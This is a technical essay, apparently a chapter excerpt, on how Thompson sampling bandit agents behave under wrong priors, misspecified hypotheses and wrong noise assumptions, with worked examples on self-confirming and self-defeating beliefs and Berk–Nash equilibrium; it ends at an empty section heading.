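The hard problem for small p also has a safe and a risky arm. The safe arm succeeds half the time under both hypotheses. The risky arm succeeds with probability 1/2 + Δ under the true hypothesis and 1/2 − Δ under the false one, where Δ = 1/√(8pT). For p = 1% and ten thousand rounds, Δ is about 0.035. At its initial rate, the agent would pull the risky arm about 100 times. The success rate over 100 pulls varies by about five percentage points by chance, so the agent has trouble telling 53.5% from 46.5%. This Δ makes the problem hard because the agent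 would notice a larger gap sooner and would lose less reward per mistake if the gap were smaller.

When p is close to 1, the hard problem is the reverse. The safe arm, whose success rate is known, is the better one, so the agent errs by pulling the uncertain arm. Each of these pulls provides evidence about the false hypothesis that led to it. When p is small, the agent errs by pulling the safe arm, and it learns nothing from those pulls because the arm has the same success rate under both hypotheses.

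Liu and Li's proof uses the fact that, if one of the hypotheses is true, the average of 1/(posterior probability of the true hypothesis) never changes. This is why the expected wait for the second pull in the earlier example was again a million rounds. It also means that if an agent starts with 50% on the true hypothesis, there is at most a 2% chance that bad luck will ever lower that probability to 1%.

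Other algorithms can share this sensitivity. EXP4, which treats each hypothesis as an expert and shifts weight towards those whose advice has led to higher rewards, has an upper bound that depends on p in the same way, apart from logarithmic factors. Liu and Li conjecture that no algorithm can improve on Thompson sampling's worst-case rates for any p. A standard UCB agent uses no prior and would try the risky arm almost at once, but it also could not benefit from a good prior.

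### Safe and risky arms

Cai and colleagues analyse a version of the example in which the prior depends on the length of the game. A risky arm's success rate is equally likely to be 3/4 or 1/4, but in a game of T rounds the agent initially gives 3/4 a probability of only 1/T². The safe arm again succeeds half the time.

With one arm of each kind, the agent tries the risky arm with probability 1/T² in each round until it has seen a result from it, so the chance that it ever tries that arm is at most 1/T. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the chance is one in a million per round and at most one in a thousand overall. The risky arm is the better one in half of all games, and in those games the agent loses 0.25 in nearly every round. Averaged over all games, the loss is about 0.125 per round, or 125 in total. With the correct prior, a standard bound limits the average total loss of Thompson sampling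 to 26.

A longer game does not reduce the loss per round, because the prior becomes more extreme as the number of rounds grows. With a million rounds, the agent gives the favourable hypothesis a prior probability of one in a trillion and still loses about 0.125 per round.

The same mechanism makes a good prior valuable. Under Thompson sampling, an arm with a probability below 1/T of being best gets less than one pull on average over T rounds. Suppose a news site has 1,000 articles and 10,000 rounds, and a correct model of their headlines leaves only 20 articles with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being best. Cai and colleagues' bound on the loss per round then falls from 0.59 to 0.18. If the model is wrong about one of the other 980 articles, the agent will probably never show it and so never discover the error.

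### A penalty that does not shrink

Cai and colleagues bound the regret per round for K arms and a wrong prior by

√(K ln K / (2T)) + √(KD/2),

where D is the KL divergence between the true prior and the agent's prior, averaged over the arms. The first term is the usual bound for Thompson sampling with a correct prior, and it shrinks as the game gets longer. The second is the penalty for the wrong prior, and for a given D it stays the same however long the game is.

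The penalty comes from the difference between the real world and a simulated one in which environments occur as often as the agent's prior predicts. The prior is correct in the simulated world, so the usual bound applies there. Regret per round is always between 0 and 1, so its average in the real world can exceed its average in the simulated one by at most the total variation distance between the agent's prior and the true one. That distance is at most √(KD/2).

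This argument also gives a bound on regret per round that doesn't involve the KL divergence, √(K ln K / (2T)) + ε. For two arms, ε = 0.01 and ten thousand rounds, it limits total regret to at most 83 + 100 = 183, while the quadratic bound, 2H²ε, is two million. The quadratic bound is therefore useful mainly when there are few rounds relative to the number of arms, as in the problems used to prove its lower bound.

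The table compares both versions with the actual loss per round for one safe and one risky arm over a thousand rounds. The agent gives the favourable hypothesis a probability of one in a million in both cases.

| Games in which the risky arm is better | Approximate loss per round | Bound using total variation | Bound using KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.53 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 0.0025 | 0.036 | 0.23 |

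When the risky arm is better in half of all games, the KL bound is above 1, so it gives no information. Cai and colleagues use this case only to show that a constant loss per round can persist while the KL divergence grows no faster than log T, and they do not claim that their bound is tight in general. The bound's advantage is that KL divergence is closely related to prediction error, which designers of machine learning systems already measure and minimise.

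### A trained model as the prior

Cai and colleagues replace the explicit prior with a sequence model, a neural network trained to predict each outcome from the ones before it and from a description of the arm, such as a headline. In each round, the model fills in all the outcomes the agent has not seen, one after another, and the agent pulls the arm with the highest average across observed and filled-in outcomes. If the model's predictions are correct, this procedure is Thompson sampling.

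The model has to generate whole sequences because a single prediction does not show how much there is to learn. For example, a coin known to be fair and a coin that always lands on the same unknown side both get a 50% prediction of heads on the next toss. Tossing the second coin once reveals how it will land every time, whereas tossing the fair coin reveals nothing new about it.

*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to contextual problems, in which the agent sees some information before each choice, such as features of the current visitor. The agent fits a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each context, to the completed table and follows it for that round. The penalty for an imperfect model is now √(2L), where L is the model's excess prediction loss, meaning its loss in predicting the outcomes minus the loss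 the true distribution would have. The loss for each outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to it.

This penalty does not shrink with more rounds either, and it can grow, because L is a sum over all arms and rounds. The paper's experiments have 10 arms and 500 rounds, or 5,000 possible outcomes. To keep the penalty at 0.1 per round, the total excess loss can be at most 0.005, or one millionth per outcome. With an excess of 0.001 per outcome, the penalty is above 3 per round, which is more than the maximum of 1 that any agent can lose. A designer also cannot measure L directly, because test data give the model's own loss but not the lowest loss that any model could achieve.

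The method works better in practice than these numbers suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that it had lower regret than greedy and epsilon-greedy agents using the same sequence model, in both a synthetic problem and a simulated news recommendation task. It also beat linear Thompson sampling with an uninformative prior. Sequence models with lower prediction loss led to lower regret, as the theorem suggests, so the loss is useful for choosing between models even where the bound is too large to be informative.

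### Why the standard guarantees still hold

Agrawal and Goyal's theorem guarantees logarithmic regret whatever the arms' true success probabilities are, but it assumes uniform priors, under which every arm starts with the same chance of being pulled. Zhang and colleagues stress that such results "critically assume diffuse, non-informative priors". With two arms, an agent that starts from Beta(1,1) for each has an even chance of trying the better one first, so the theorem does not rule out a lasting penalty for an agent whose prior gives that arm a one-in-a-million chance.

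The results also differ in what stays fixed as the game gets longer. The standard theorems fix the problem and the prior, so an agent that starts by giving the favourable hypothesis a probability of one in a million eventually discovers the better arm, and its average loss per round falls towards zero. In Cai and colleagues' example, the prior gets worse as the game gets longer, so the agent never has enough rounds to overcome it. A bound that covers every prior at a given distance must therefore include a lasting penalty, but that penalty is too pessimistic in the long run for any single prior with a grain of truth.

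A diffuse prior can work well even if it gives the exact truth little probability. Suppose each of ten arms could have any success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point. A uniform prior gives the true combination a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, which would make a bound of order √(T/p) useless. But each arm has a 10% chance of being pulled first, and each result is evidence about all the combinations that give that arm the same success rate. Liu and Li's worst cases lack this structure. When it is present, the probability the agent gives to the best arm being best matters far more than the probability it gives to the exact truth.

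Diffuse priors can also hurt performance. In one of Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, there are 16 possible tasks, each with a different best arm, and four of the tasks account for 90% of cases. Thompson sampling with the correct prior picks the best arm in the first round about 20% of the time, compared with 6% for a uniform prior over the tasks. Cai and colleagues found that Thompson sampling with uniform priors had higher regret than their trained model because it did not use the descriptions of the arms.

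Liu and Li suggest that Thompson sampling may need a modification that makes it less sensitive to the prior, but they leave open whether the modified algorithm could still benefit from a good prior. One simple modification is to pull every arm with a probability of at least 1% in each round. In the one-in-a-million example, the agent would collect the 25 results it needs in about 2,500 rounds, instead of waiting a million rounds for the first. In games where the risky arm is the worse one, the extra pulls would lower the average reward by 0.0025 per round. Over a thousand rounds, though, the agent would get only about ten results, usually too few to overcome the prior.

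## When none of the agent's hypotheses is true

A wrong prior can delay an agent by many rounds, but if one of its hypotheses is true, the agent will eventually find it given informative data. When none is true, the data can only favour the hypothesis that predicts them least badly. That hypothesis may depend on which arms the agent pulls, which in turn depends on its beliefs. Because of this feedback, Thompson sampling can settle on the best arm, settle on a worse one, or switch between arms forever.

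### Learning without choosing

Berk proved in 1966 that if an agent only observes, so that its actions don't affect the data, its posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) illustrates this with a fair coin and an agent that considers only heads probabilities of 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The posterior settles on 0.6, and the agent becomes as certain of this false hypothesis as it would of a true one. The KL divergence is 0.020 for 0.6 and 0.087 for 0.3, the next best. On average, each toss adds the difference, 0.067, to the log odds of 0.6 against 0.3, so 100 tosses typically multiply those odds by about 800.

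If two hypotheses fit equally well, the agent's beliefs may never settle. For example, if a coin is fair but the agent considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads, each head or tail shifts the odds by the same factor in opposite directions. The logarithm of the odds is then a random walk with no tendency either way, so the agent swings forever between near-certainty that the coin favours heads and near-certainty that it favours tails, whatever prior it started with. An agent that only observes will do this only if the hypotheses happen to tie exactly, but an agent that chooses its own data can produce the tie by its behaviour.

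### The drift

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out what Thompson sampling does with two arms and two hypotheses, either or both of which may be false. Call the hypotheses V and G, and let π be the agent's current probability for V. The log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)), are zero when the agent considers the two equally likely, and they rise as it becomes surer of V. Each reward adds the logarithm of its likelihood under V divided by its likelihood under G. The average amount that a pull of arm i adds is that arm's drift:

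Δᵢ = KL(truth, G) − KL(truth, V), both for rewards from arm i.

A positive drift means that V predicts arm i's rewards better than G does, so pulling the arm tends to strengthen belief in V. If V recommends arm 1 and G recommends arm 2, Thompson sampling pulls arm 1 with probability π, and the average change in the log-odds over the next round is

πΔ₁ + (1 − π)Δ₂.

When rewards have normally distributed noise with variance 1, and the agent knows this, the KL divergence is half the squared error in the predicted mean. Suppose V predicts means of 1 for arm 1 and 0 for arm 2, while G predicts 0 and 0.5. If the true means are 0.9 and 0.45, the drifts are

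Δ₁ = (0.9 − 0)²/2 − (0.9 − 1)²/2 = 0.405 − 0.005 = 0.4

Δ₂ = (0.45 − 0.5)²/2 − (0.45 − 0)²/2 = 0.00125 − 0.10125 = −0.1.

The sign depends only on which prediction is closer to the true mean. Arm 1 favours V if its true mean is above 0.5, halfway between the predictions of 0 and 1. Arm 2 favours V if its true mean is below 0.25.

### The four cases

Dai and colleagues show that the long-run outcome depends on whether the hypotheses recommend the same arm and, if they don't, on the signs of the two drifts. In the table, V recommends arm 1 and G recommends arm 2, except where the two agree. "The gap" is the difference between the arms' true means.

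| Case | Drifts | Where beliefs go | Arms pulled in the long run | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Only the recommended arm's drift matters | To the hypothesis that fits that arm better | The recommended arm, from the start | 0 if that arm is best, otherwise the gap |
| Uniform dominance | Both positive or both negative | To V if positive, to G if negative | The arm that the winning hypothesis recommends | 0 if that arm is best, otherwise the gap |
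| Self-confirming | Δ₁ > 0 > Δ₂ | To V or to G, depending on chance | One arm | 0 or the gap, depending on chance |
| Self-defeating | Δ₁ < 0 < Δ₂ | Nowhere: they keep fluctuating | Both | The gap times the worse arm's share of pulls |

The theorems do not cover the case where the hypotheses disagree and the drift is exactly zero. With V and G as above, four pairs of true means together produce every outcome that can occur when the hypotheses disagree.

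| True means | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Case | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.075 | V dominates | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.35 | −0.1 | −0.05 | G dominates | 0.05 |
| 0.9 and 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.1 | Self-confirming | 0 or 0.45 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.075 | Self-defeating | 0.17 |

Arm 1 is better in every row, and V always ranks the arms correctly. Thompson sampling reliably finds the better arm only in the first row.

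### Agreement and dominance

If both hypotheses recommend the same arm, Thompson sampling never pulls the other one. The agent then observes rewards from only one arm, so Berk's result applies. Its beliefs may still change a great deal without changing its actions. If the two hypotheses fit that arm equally well, then in any late round the agent is nearly certain of one of them, with either equally likely. These changes in belief do not affect regret, which is zero if the shared recommendation is right and grows linearly if it is wrong.

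Under uniform dominance, one hypothesis predicts both arms better than the other does, so its probability approaches 1 from any prior that does not exclude it. This is harmless if it also recommends the better arm. Dai and colleagues' summary of regret for two arms lists zero for this case, but it assumes that the dominant hypothesis recommends arm 1 and that arm 1 is better. Their general formula for many hypotheses does not assume this, so regret is the difference in expected reward between the best arm and the arm the dominant hypothesis recommends.

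If the true means are 0.4 for arm 1 and 0.35 for arm 2, V is off by 0.6 on arm 1 and 0.35 on arm 2, while G is off by 0.4 and 0.15. The posterior therefore concentrates on G, even though G ranks the arms in the wrong order, and the agent ends up always pulling arm 2. It then earns 0.05 less per round than it would from arm 1, or about 500 less over ten thousand rounds. A hypothesis can predict both arms fairly well and still rank them in the wrong order. More exploration would not help, because every pull of either arm favours G on average.

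### Self-confirming hypotheses

With true means of 0.9 and 0.45, the rewards from each arm favour the hypothesis that recommends it, V for arm 1 and G for arm 2. The more the agent believes a hypothesis, the more it pulls the arm that hypothesis recommends. The average change in the log-odds is zero when 0.4π = 0.1(1 − π), which gives π = 20%. Beliefs tend to move towards V when π is above 20% and towards G when it is below.

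An agent that starts with even odds is well above the tipping point, but random variation in rewards can push it below. A single reward is enough if it is below about −0.89 on the first pull of arm 1 or above about 3.0 on the first pull of arm 2. This happens in about 2% of first rounds, and a run of smaller surprises can have the same effect.

Dai and colleagues prove that the agent's beliefs settle on V with some probability between 0 and 1, and otherwise on G. The probability of settling on V depends on the starting odds, and it must equal its own average after one more round. Solving that condition numerically for the example gives about 76% from even odds, and in the other 24% of runs the agent gets stuck on the worse arm. If the agent starts with a 5% belief in V, the probability falls to about 21%. An appendix to the paper gives the probability of settling on V as −Δ₂/(Δ₁ − Δ₂), but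 that formula is actually for the tipping point, which is 20% here.

The lock-in is worse than the long waits that a bad prior can cause. In the earlier example of a safe arm and a risky one, pulling the safe arm left the agent's beliefs unchanged, so it would eventually try the risky one. Here, every pull of arm 2 lowers the log-odds of V by 0.1 on average. A hundred pulls typically divide the odds by about 22,000, and the chance of returning to arm 1 shrinks so fast that the agent eventually stops pulling it for good. It then loses 0.45 per round, or 4,500 over ten thousand rounds, twice as much as if it chose between the arms by tossing a coin.

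### Self-defeating hypotheses

With true means of 0.4 and 0.1, each hypothesis predicts poorly for the arm it recommends. V predicts a mean of 1 for arm 1, which is further from 0.4 than G's prediction of 0. When the agent acts on V, it pulls arm 1, and the rewards shift its belief towards G. G predicts 0.5 for arm 2, where the true mean is 0.1, so acting on G shifts the agent's belief back towards V.

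The posterior never settles. Dai and colleagues prove that its distribution approaches a fixed one that covers the whole range between 0 and 1, whatever the prior. The share x of rounds in which the agent pulls arm 1 follows from the drifts. Because the log-odds do not run off in either direction, their average change per round must approach zero:

−0.1x + 0.075(1 − x) = 0, so x = 3/7, or about 43%.

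At this mixture, both hypotheses have an average KL divergence of 0.08 from the truth. The agent's choices produced this tie, whereas the coin-watcher could see one only by coincidence.

The agent pulls the worse arm in 4/7 of rounds and loses 0.3 each time, so its average regret is about 0.17 per round, compared with 0.15 for choosing arms by coin toss. A rough calculation that treats the log-odds as changing continuously suggests that the agent is nevertheless more than 99% sure of one hypothesis or the other in about a quarter of all rounds. Someone who inspected it in one of those rounds could easily conclude that it had finished learning.

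Dai and colleagues also simulated these cases, with 300 runs of 500 rounds each. One hypothesis predicted means of 1 and −1, and the other predicted −1 and 1. When the true means were 0.6 and 0.2, beliefs went to one extreme or the other. When they were −0.2 and −0.6, beliefs kept fluctuating and average regret stayed above zero.

### A monopolist with the wrong demand curve

Dai and colleagues apply the classification to a monopolist that learns about demand while setting prices. True average sales at price p are ω* − βp, where β measures how strongly buyers react to price. The firm assumes the wrong slope, b, and considers two possible values for the intercept, a high one and a low one. It has no costs, so its best price under an intercept ω is ω/(2b). The high-intercept hypothesis therefore recommends the higher price. With noise of variance 1, the drift at price p, counted as positive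 when it favours the high intercept, is

Δ(p) = (difference between the intercepts) × (ω* − average of the intercepts + (b − β)p).

If the firm overestimates price sensitivity (b > β), the drift is larger at the high price than at the low one, so either the hypotheses are self-confirming or one dominates. If the firm underestimates price sensitivity, the drift is larger at the low price, so either one hypothesis dominates or the hypotheses are self-defeating.

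Suppose the firm assumes a slope of 1 and considers intercepts of 10 and 8, for which the best prices would be 5 and 4. The true slope is 1.5 and the true intercept is 11.25.

| Price | Sales predicted by the high intercept | Sales predicted by the low intercept | True average sales | Drift | True average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3.75 | −0.5 | 18.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 5.25 | 0.5 | 21 |

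At the high price, sales are closer to the low-intercept prediction, so the firm moves towards the low price. At the low price, sales are closer to the high-intercept prediction, so the firm moves back. It ends up charging each price half the time and earns an average of 1.125 less per round than if it always charged 4. Demand never changes, though an outsider might think shifts in demand caused the price changes.

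If the true slope is 0.5 and the true intercept is 6.75, the drifts change sign and the hypotheses become self-confirming. The firm may then settle permanently on a price of 4, which earns 19 on average, even though a price of 5 earns 21.25.

In this example, only a narrow range of intercepts leads to cycling. With a true slope of 1.5, the true intercept must be between 11 and 11.5. Outside that range, one hypothesis dominates.

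Dai and colleagues suggest that a firm could diagnose its situation by checking whether its demand models disagree about the best price and which model the evidence at each price favours. This is of limited use with only two prices, because a firm that knows average sales at each price well enough to work out the drifts also knows which price earns more and no longer needs either model. The diagnosis is more useful when there are too many prices to test each one.

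### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Economists had already developed a way to describe where a misspecified learner can come to rest. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for agents whose hypotheses may all be false. For a single agent, it consists of a probability for each action and a belief over hypotheses that satisfy two conditions:

1. Every action the agent takes with positive probability has the highest expected reward under the belief.
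2. The belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, averaged over actions in proportion to how often the agent takes them.

The averaging in the second condition captures the feedback loop, because a hypothesis only has to fit the data that the agent's own behaviour produces. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if agents maximise expected reward in each round and their behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium. The proof adds small random disturbances to rewards, so that behaviour changes smoothly with beliefs. The theorem does not guarantee that behaviour will settle.

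In the two-arm example, if arm 1 favours V, it is an equilibrium for the agent to believe V and always pull arm 1. If arm 2 favours G, it is an equilibrium to believe G and always pull arm 2. When the hypotheses are self-confirming, both conditions hold, so both are equilibria. Esponda and Pouzo's theory allows either, while Thompson sampling reaches each with a definite probability that depends on the prior. Under dominance only one condition holds, and under self-defeat neither does.

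Esponda and Pouzo give a pricing example with no equilibrium in which the firm always charges the same price. A monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The firm assumes that average sales at price p are a − bp, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5, but the true values are 42 and 4. If it always charges 10, every best-fitting hypothesis implies that 2 would earn more. If it always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3, which predicts sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at the high price, compared with revenue of 68 at the low price. In the only equilibrium, the firm charges 2 in 35 of every 36 rounds and believes that both prices earn the same.

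Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, had studied a special case of this monopolist. According to Esponda and Pouzo, Nyarko found that no single price is a steady state. Dai and colleagues credit Nyarko with first showing that such a firm can cycle forever.

Dai and colleagues place the self-defeating case outside the Berk–Nash framework because the agent's beliefs never settle. But when the true means are 0.4 and 0.1, there is a Berk–Nash equilibrium that correctly predicts how often Thompson sampling pulls each arm in the long run. In this equilibrium, the agent pulls arm 1 in 3/7 of rounds, which makes V and G fit equally well, and gives V a probability of 1/3, which makes the arms look equally good. The equilibrium does not describe the agent's beliefs under Thompson sampling, where the probability of V keeps moving and averages 3/7.

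### What the choice rule contributes

The drifts depend only on the true rewards and the hypotheses. Dai and colleagues point out that the classification therefore also applies to other rules that choose actions from the posterior, and that the rule determines how quickly behaviour responds to belief. Thompson sampling responds smoothly, while a greedy agent switches arms at the belief where the arms' expected rewards are equal (π = 1/3 in the example). A rule that draws several hypotheses and follows the majority falls in between.

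For self-defeating hypotheses, changing the rule for choosing arms can leave regret unchanged. A greedy agent pulls arm 1 when π is above 1/3, and the rewards lower its belief; it pulls arm 2 when π is below 1/3, and the rewards raise it. Its log-odds do not diverge either, so the same equation applies and it also pulls arm 1 in 3/7 of rounds. The regret of 0.17 per round comes from the hypotheses, and Thompson sampling's random draws only affect how beliefs fluctuate.

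When the hypotheses are self-confirming, the exploration rule affects how often the agent ends up on the worse arm. Forced exploration can keep the agent from getting stuck there, but it takes far more than the 1% of pulls that was enough to correct a very bad prior in a long game. If the agent is nearly certain of G but must pull arm 1 in a share q of rounds, the average change in its log-odds is 0.4q − 0.1(1 − q) per round, which is positive only if q is above 20%. If the rule requires at least 20% of pulls on each arm, the agent keeps losing 0.09 per round after it has settled on V, because it must still pull arm 2. When the wrong hypothesis dominates, no amount of exploration changes which hypothesis wins.

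Whether the agent's behaviour settles down also depends on which hypotheses it considers. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) proved that beliefs and actions converge in a class of misspecified problems where actions and unknown quantities vary continuously and a single number summarises the agent's beliefs. Dai and colleagues observe that their monopolist, with the same slope error, would reach one stable equilibrium instead of cycling if it considered a continuous range of intercepts and maximised expected profit. They attribute the difference to the combination of discrete hypotheses and Thompson sampling. But a greedy firm limited to the two intercepts and two prices would also keep switching, so the cycle does not require Thompson sampling.

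### More than two hypotheses

With many hypotheses, each arm has a list of drifts, one for each hypothesis measured against a common reference. The average movement of beliefs in any round is a mixture of these lists, weighted by the agent's current probability of pulling each arm. Dai and colleagues first check whether any mixture makes all the drifts cancel. If none does, beliefs move steadily in some direction and the probability of at least one hypothesis becomes negligible. They then repeat the check on the remaining hypotheses.

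If the drifts can cancel, the outcome depends on what happens near the balance point. Beliefs may return to it after each disturbance, so the agent keeps mixing several hypotheses forever, or move away until some hypotheses drop out. The paper gives conditions that guarantee one or the other, but some problems satisfy neither, and it leaves open whether more complicated cycles can occur. A large set of hypotheses can also shrink to two that defeat each other, in which case the agent never settles on one.

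If the drifts were independent random numbers, equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of a balance existing among all m hypotheses would be 2^(1−m), which is 50% for two hypotheses and about 0.2% for ten. These figures are only a rough guide, because real hypotheses about the same arms usually make related predictions, but they suggest that large sets usually lose members.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, 2025), an earlier version of this work, simulated a more complex problem in which the agent assumed that reward was a quadratic function of a continuous action. In one test, the true rewards followed such a curve except in a narrow band of actions, where they were lower. The runs did not all converge on the same most probable hypothesis, and average regret levelled off at a positive value instead of falling towards zero. Dai still describes performance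 as relatively robust because the loss per round stayed bounded. This is a weak standard, since an agent that always chose the same bad action would also meet it.

A larger set of hypotheses can help even if all of them are false. When the true means are 0.4 and 0.35, adding a third hypothesis that predicts 0.5 and 0.4 leads the agent to settle on arm 1. The new hypothesis is wrong about both arms, but it is closer than V and G on each and ranks them correctly, so the posterior concentrates on it. Standard Thompson sampling goes further by estimating each arm separately. With a broad normal prior over each mean, its hypotheses would include the true pair of means in all four rows of the example, and neither arm's rewards would distort its beliefs about the other. But the agent would have to learn about each arm from that arm's rewards alone, which the hypotheses linking the arms were meant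 to avoid.

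## Wrong noise levels, approximate reward functions and approximate posteriors

Even an agent that estimates each arm separately has to assume how noisy the rewards are. If it has too many arms to estimate separately, it may need a reward formula that is only approximately correct. If its model is complicated, it can only approximate the posterior. With any of these errors, an agent can predict rewards well and still have linear or nearly linear regret.

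### Too little noise

Suppose an agent with a broad prior assumes that rewards have normally distributed noise with variance σ², while the true variance is σ₀². After n pulls of an arm, its posterior for the arm's mean has a standard deviation of about σ/√n, but the observed average typically misses the true mean by σ₀/√n. If σ² is 1 and σ₀² is 4, then after 25 pulls the agent expects an error of about 0.2, while the typical error is 0.4.

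This makes it harder to recover from bad luck. If the better arm's observed average is 0.6 below the other's after 25 pulls of each, an agent with the right variance still pulls the better arm 14% of the time. The overconfident agent pulls it 1.7% of the time, so it collects the evidence that would correct its mistake at about one-eighth the rate.

Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, work out how much this costs in the long run. For two arms with normal rewards, they show that

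P(the agent pulls the worse arm more than x times) ≈ x^(−σ²/σ₀²),

where ≈ ignores factors that change more slowly than any power of x. They prove this for a UCB rule designed for normal rewards and state that it also holds for Thompson sampling with normal priors. If the true variance exceeds the assumed one, average regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²) instead of log T. The table leaves out constants.

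| True variance divided by assumed variance | Chance of pulling the worse arm in a large share of 10,000 rounds | Growth of average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | log T |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | T^(1/2) |
| 4 | 1 in 10 | T^(3/4) |

The exponent comes from two quantities. If an arm's average is lower than the other's by g, the agent pulls it only about 2σ² ln T / g² times in T rounds. For the better arm to look that bad, its rewards over those pulls must average g + Δ below their true mean, where Δ is the real gap between the arms. The probability of n such pulls is about exp(−n(g + Δ)²/(2σ₀²)). With n = 2σ² ln T / g², this becomes

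T^(−(σ²/σ₀²)(1 + Δ/g)²).

The exponent approaches −σ²/σ₀² as g grows. Very large regret is therefore most likely to come from a short run of very low rewards from the best arm, after which the agent rarely tries that arm again. A lucky run from the worse arm is a much less likely cause, because the agent keeps pulling that arm and the luck would have to last.

Even with the right variance, the exponent is −1, which is only just enough to keep average regret logarithmic. Regret can still be very large in rare cases, and Fan and Glynn show that the average of squared regret grows almost as fast as T. The exponent is lower when rewards are 0 or 1. For the UCB rule with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, it is about −1.32.

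That margin disappears if successive rewards from an arm depend on each other. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, the best arm succeeds 80% of the time overall, but 87.5% of the time after a success and 50% after a failure. The second-best arm succeeds 70% of the time. A UCB rule that treats the rewards as independent has an exponent of −0.58, so its average regret grows roughly as T^0.42, even though it correctly assumes that each reward is 0 or 1 with a fixed overall average.

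### Why nearly equal arms hide the error

In another paper, *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime*, Fan and Glynn (2021) reach the apparently opposite conclusion that a small error in the assumed variance has a small effect on regret. They study problems in which the gap between the arms shrinks in proportion to 1/√T as the number of rounds, T, grows. In the limit, the agent's behaviour follows a continuous random process that depends on the rewards only through their means and variances. Regret in these problems is of order √T and changes continuously with the true variance.

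If two arms have a gap of 0.01 and noise of variance 1, then even after 5,000 pulls of each, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of 0.02, twice the gap. Over those 10,000 rounds, even an agent with a perfect model would pull the worse arm in a large share of rounds. Mistaking the worse arm for the better one is common whatever variance the agent assumes, and it can never reduce the total expected reward by more than 100.

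The fragility result instead keeps the gap fixed and lets the number of rounds grow. A correct agent then finds the better arm almost every time and loses only order log T on average. Because this average loss is so small, even a very rare failure matters if it makes the agent lose an amount proportional to T. The two results are compatible because one describes the period before the agent can tell the arms apart and the other a much longer period afterwards.

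The size of the error also affects how soon the fragility shows. If the assumed variance is 90% of the true one, average regret eventually grows roughly as T^0.1, which does not overtake ln T until T is about 3 × 10¹⁵. If the assumed variance is half the true one, regret eventually grows roughly as T^0.5, which is already 1,000 at a million rounds, when ln T is about 14. These figures ignore constants, but they suggest that a designer should worry much more about being wrong by a factor of two than by a few percent.

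### Widening the posterior

The simplest remedy is to assume more noise than seems necessary. Fan and Glynn prove that multiplying the assumed variance by 1 + b in their UCB rule for normal rewards keeps regret logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the variance originally assumed. This also multiplies the main term of regret by 1 + b. They prove this guarantee only for UCB, but their formula for the chance of a disaster implies that widening the posterior makes disasters rarer under Thompson sampling too.

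Suppose the true variance is 4 and the gap is 0.1. Over a million rounds, the main term of regret is about 276 for an agent that assumes a variance of 1, and 1,105 for one that assumes 4, so the first agent does better in a typical run. But T^(3/4) is about 32,000 pulls of the worse arm, or 3,200 in regret, so a few very bad runs could make the first agent's average much higher. A designer who compared the two agents in a few test runs would probably choose the wrong one.

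Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, study the same change for a different purpose. Experimenters often want confidence intervals for the arms' means as well as high reward, and the standard formulas work if the number of pulls of each arm is nearly predictable. Ordinary Thompson sampling can violate this condition when several arms tie for best, because the split of pulls among them is random. In 2025, Halder and colleagues proposed widening the posterior and proved that this works for two arms. Yan and Zhong extend the proof to any fixed number of arms. When the variance of the draws is multiplied by s, the tied arms get equal shares of the pulls in the long run, and each worse arm gets about 2s ln T / Δ² pulls. Adding a UCB-like bonus to each arm's posterior mean has the same effect.

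The factor s must grow faster than ln ln T, which is only 2.6 at a million rounds, so the extra regret grows slowly. Yan and Zhong assume noise of variance 1, but rescaling all the rewards does not change which draw is largest, so their theorem also covers any fixed variance that the arms share. The theorem describes pull counts only in typical runs, where an overconfident agent also does well, so it does not by itself show that widening prevents the rare, very bad runs that dominate average regret.

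### Favouring hypotheses with high rewards

Yan and Zhong relate their bonus to Feel-Good Thompson sampling, which Tong Zhang proposed in 2021 because ordinary Thompson sampling can explore too little in some problems. The method shifts the posterior towards hypotheses under which high rewards are available. In each round, it does the usual update and also multiplies each hypothesis's probability by exp(λ × the reward of the best arm under that hypothesis), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A larger λ makes the shift stronger.

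In the earlier example with a safe arm and a risky arm, the favourable hypothesis has a prior probability of one in a million. The best available reward is 0.75 under that hypothesis and 0.5 under the other, so each round multiplies the odds of the favourable hypothesis by exp(0.25λ), even if the agent only pulls the safe arm. With λ = 0.1, the odds become even after about 550 rounds, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling first pulls the risky arm after a million rounds on average.

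If the risky arm is worse, the tilt keeps pushing the agent back to it. Each pull lowers the log-odds of the favourable hypothesis by 0.55 on average, while the tilt raises them by 0.025 per round. The two effects balance when the agent pulls the risky arm in about 4.6% of rounds, so the agent loses 0.011 per round for as long as λ stays the same. A designer can reduce this loss by choosing a smaller λ for longer games. With λ = 0.01, the lasting loss falls to about 0.001 per round, but the odds take about 5,500 rounds to become even.

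The tilt only reweights the existing hypotheses, so it cannot make up for the lack of one that ranks the arms correctly.

### Rewards that are almost linear

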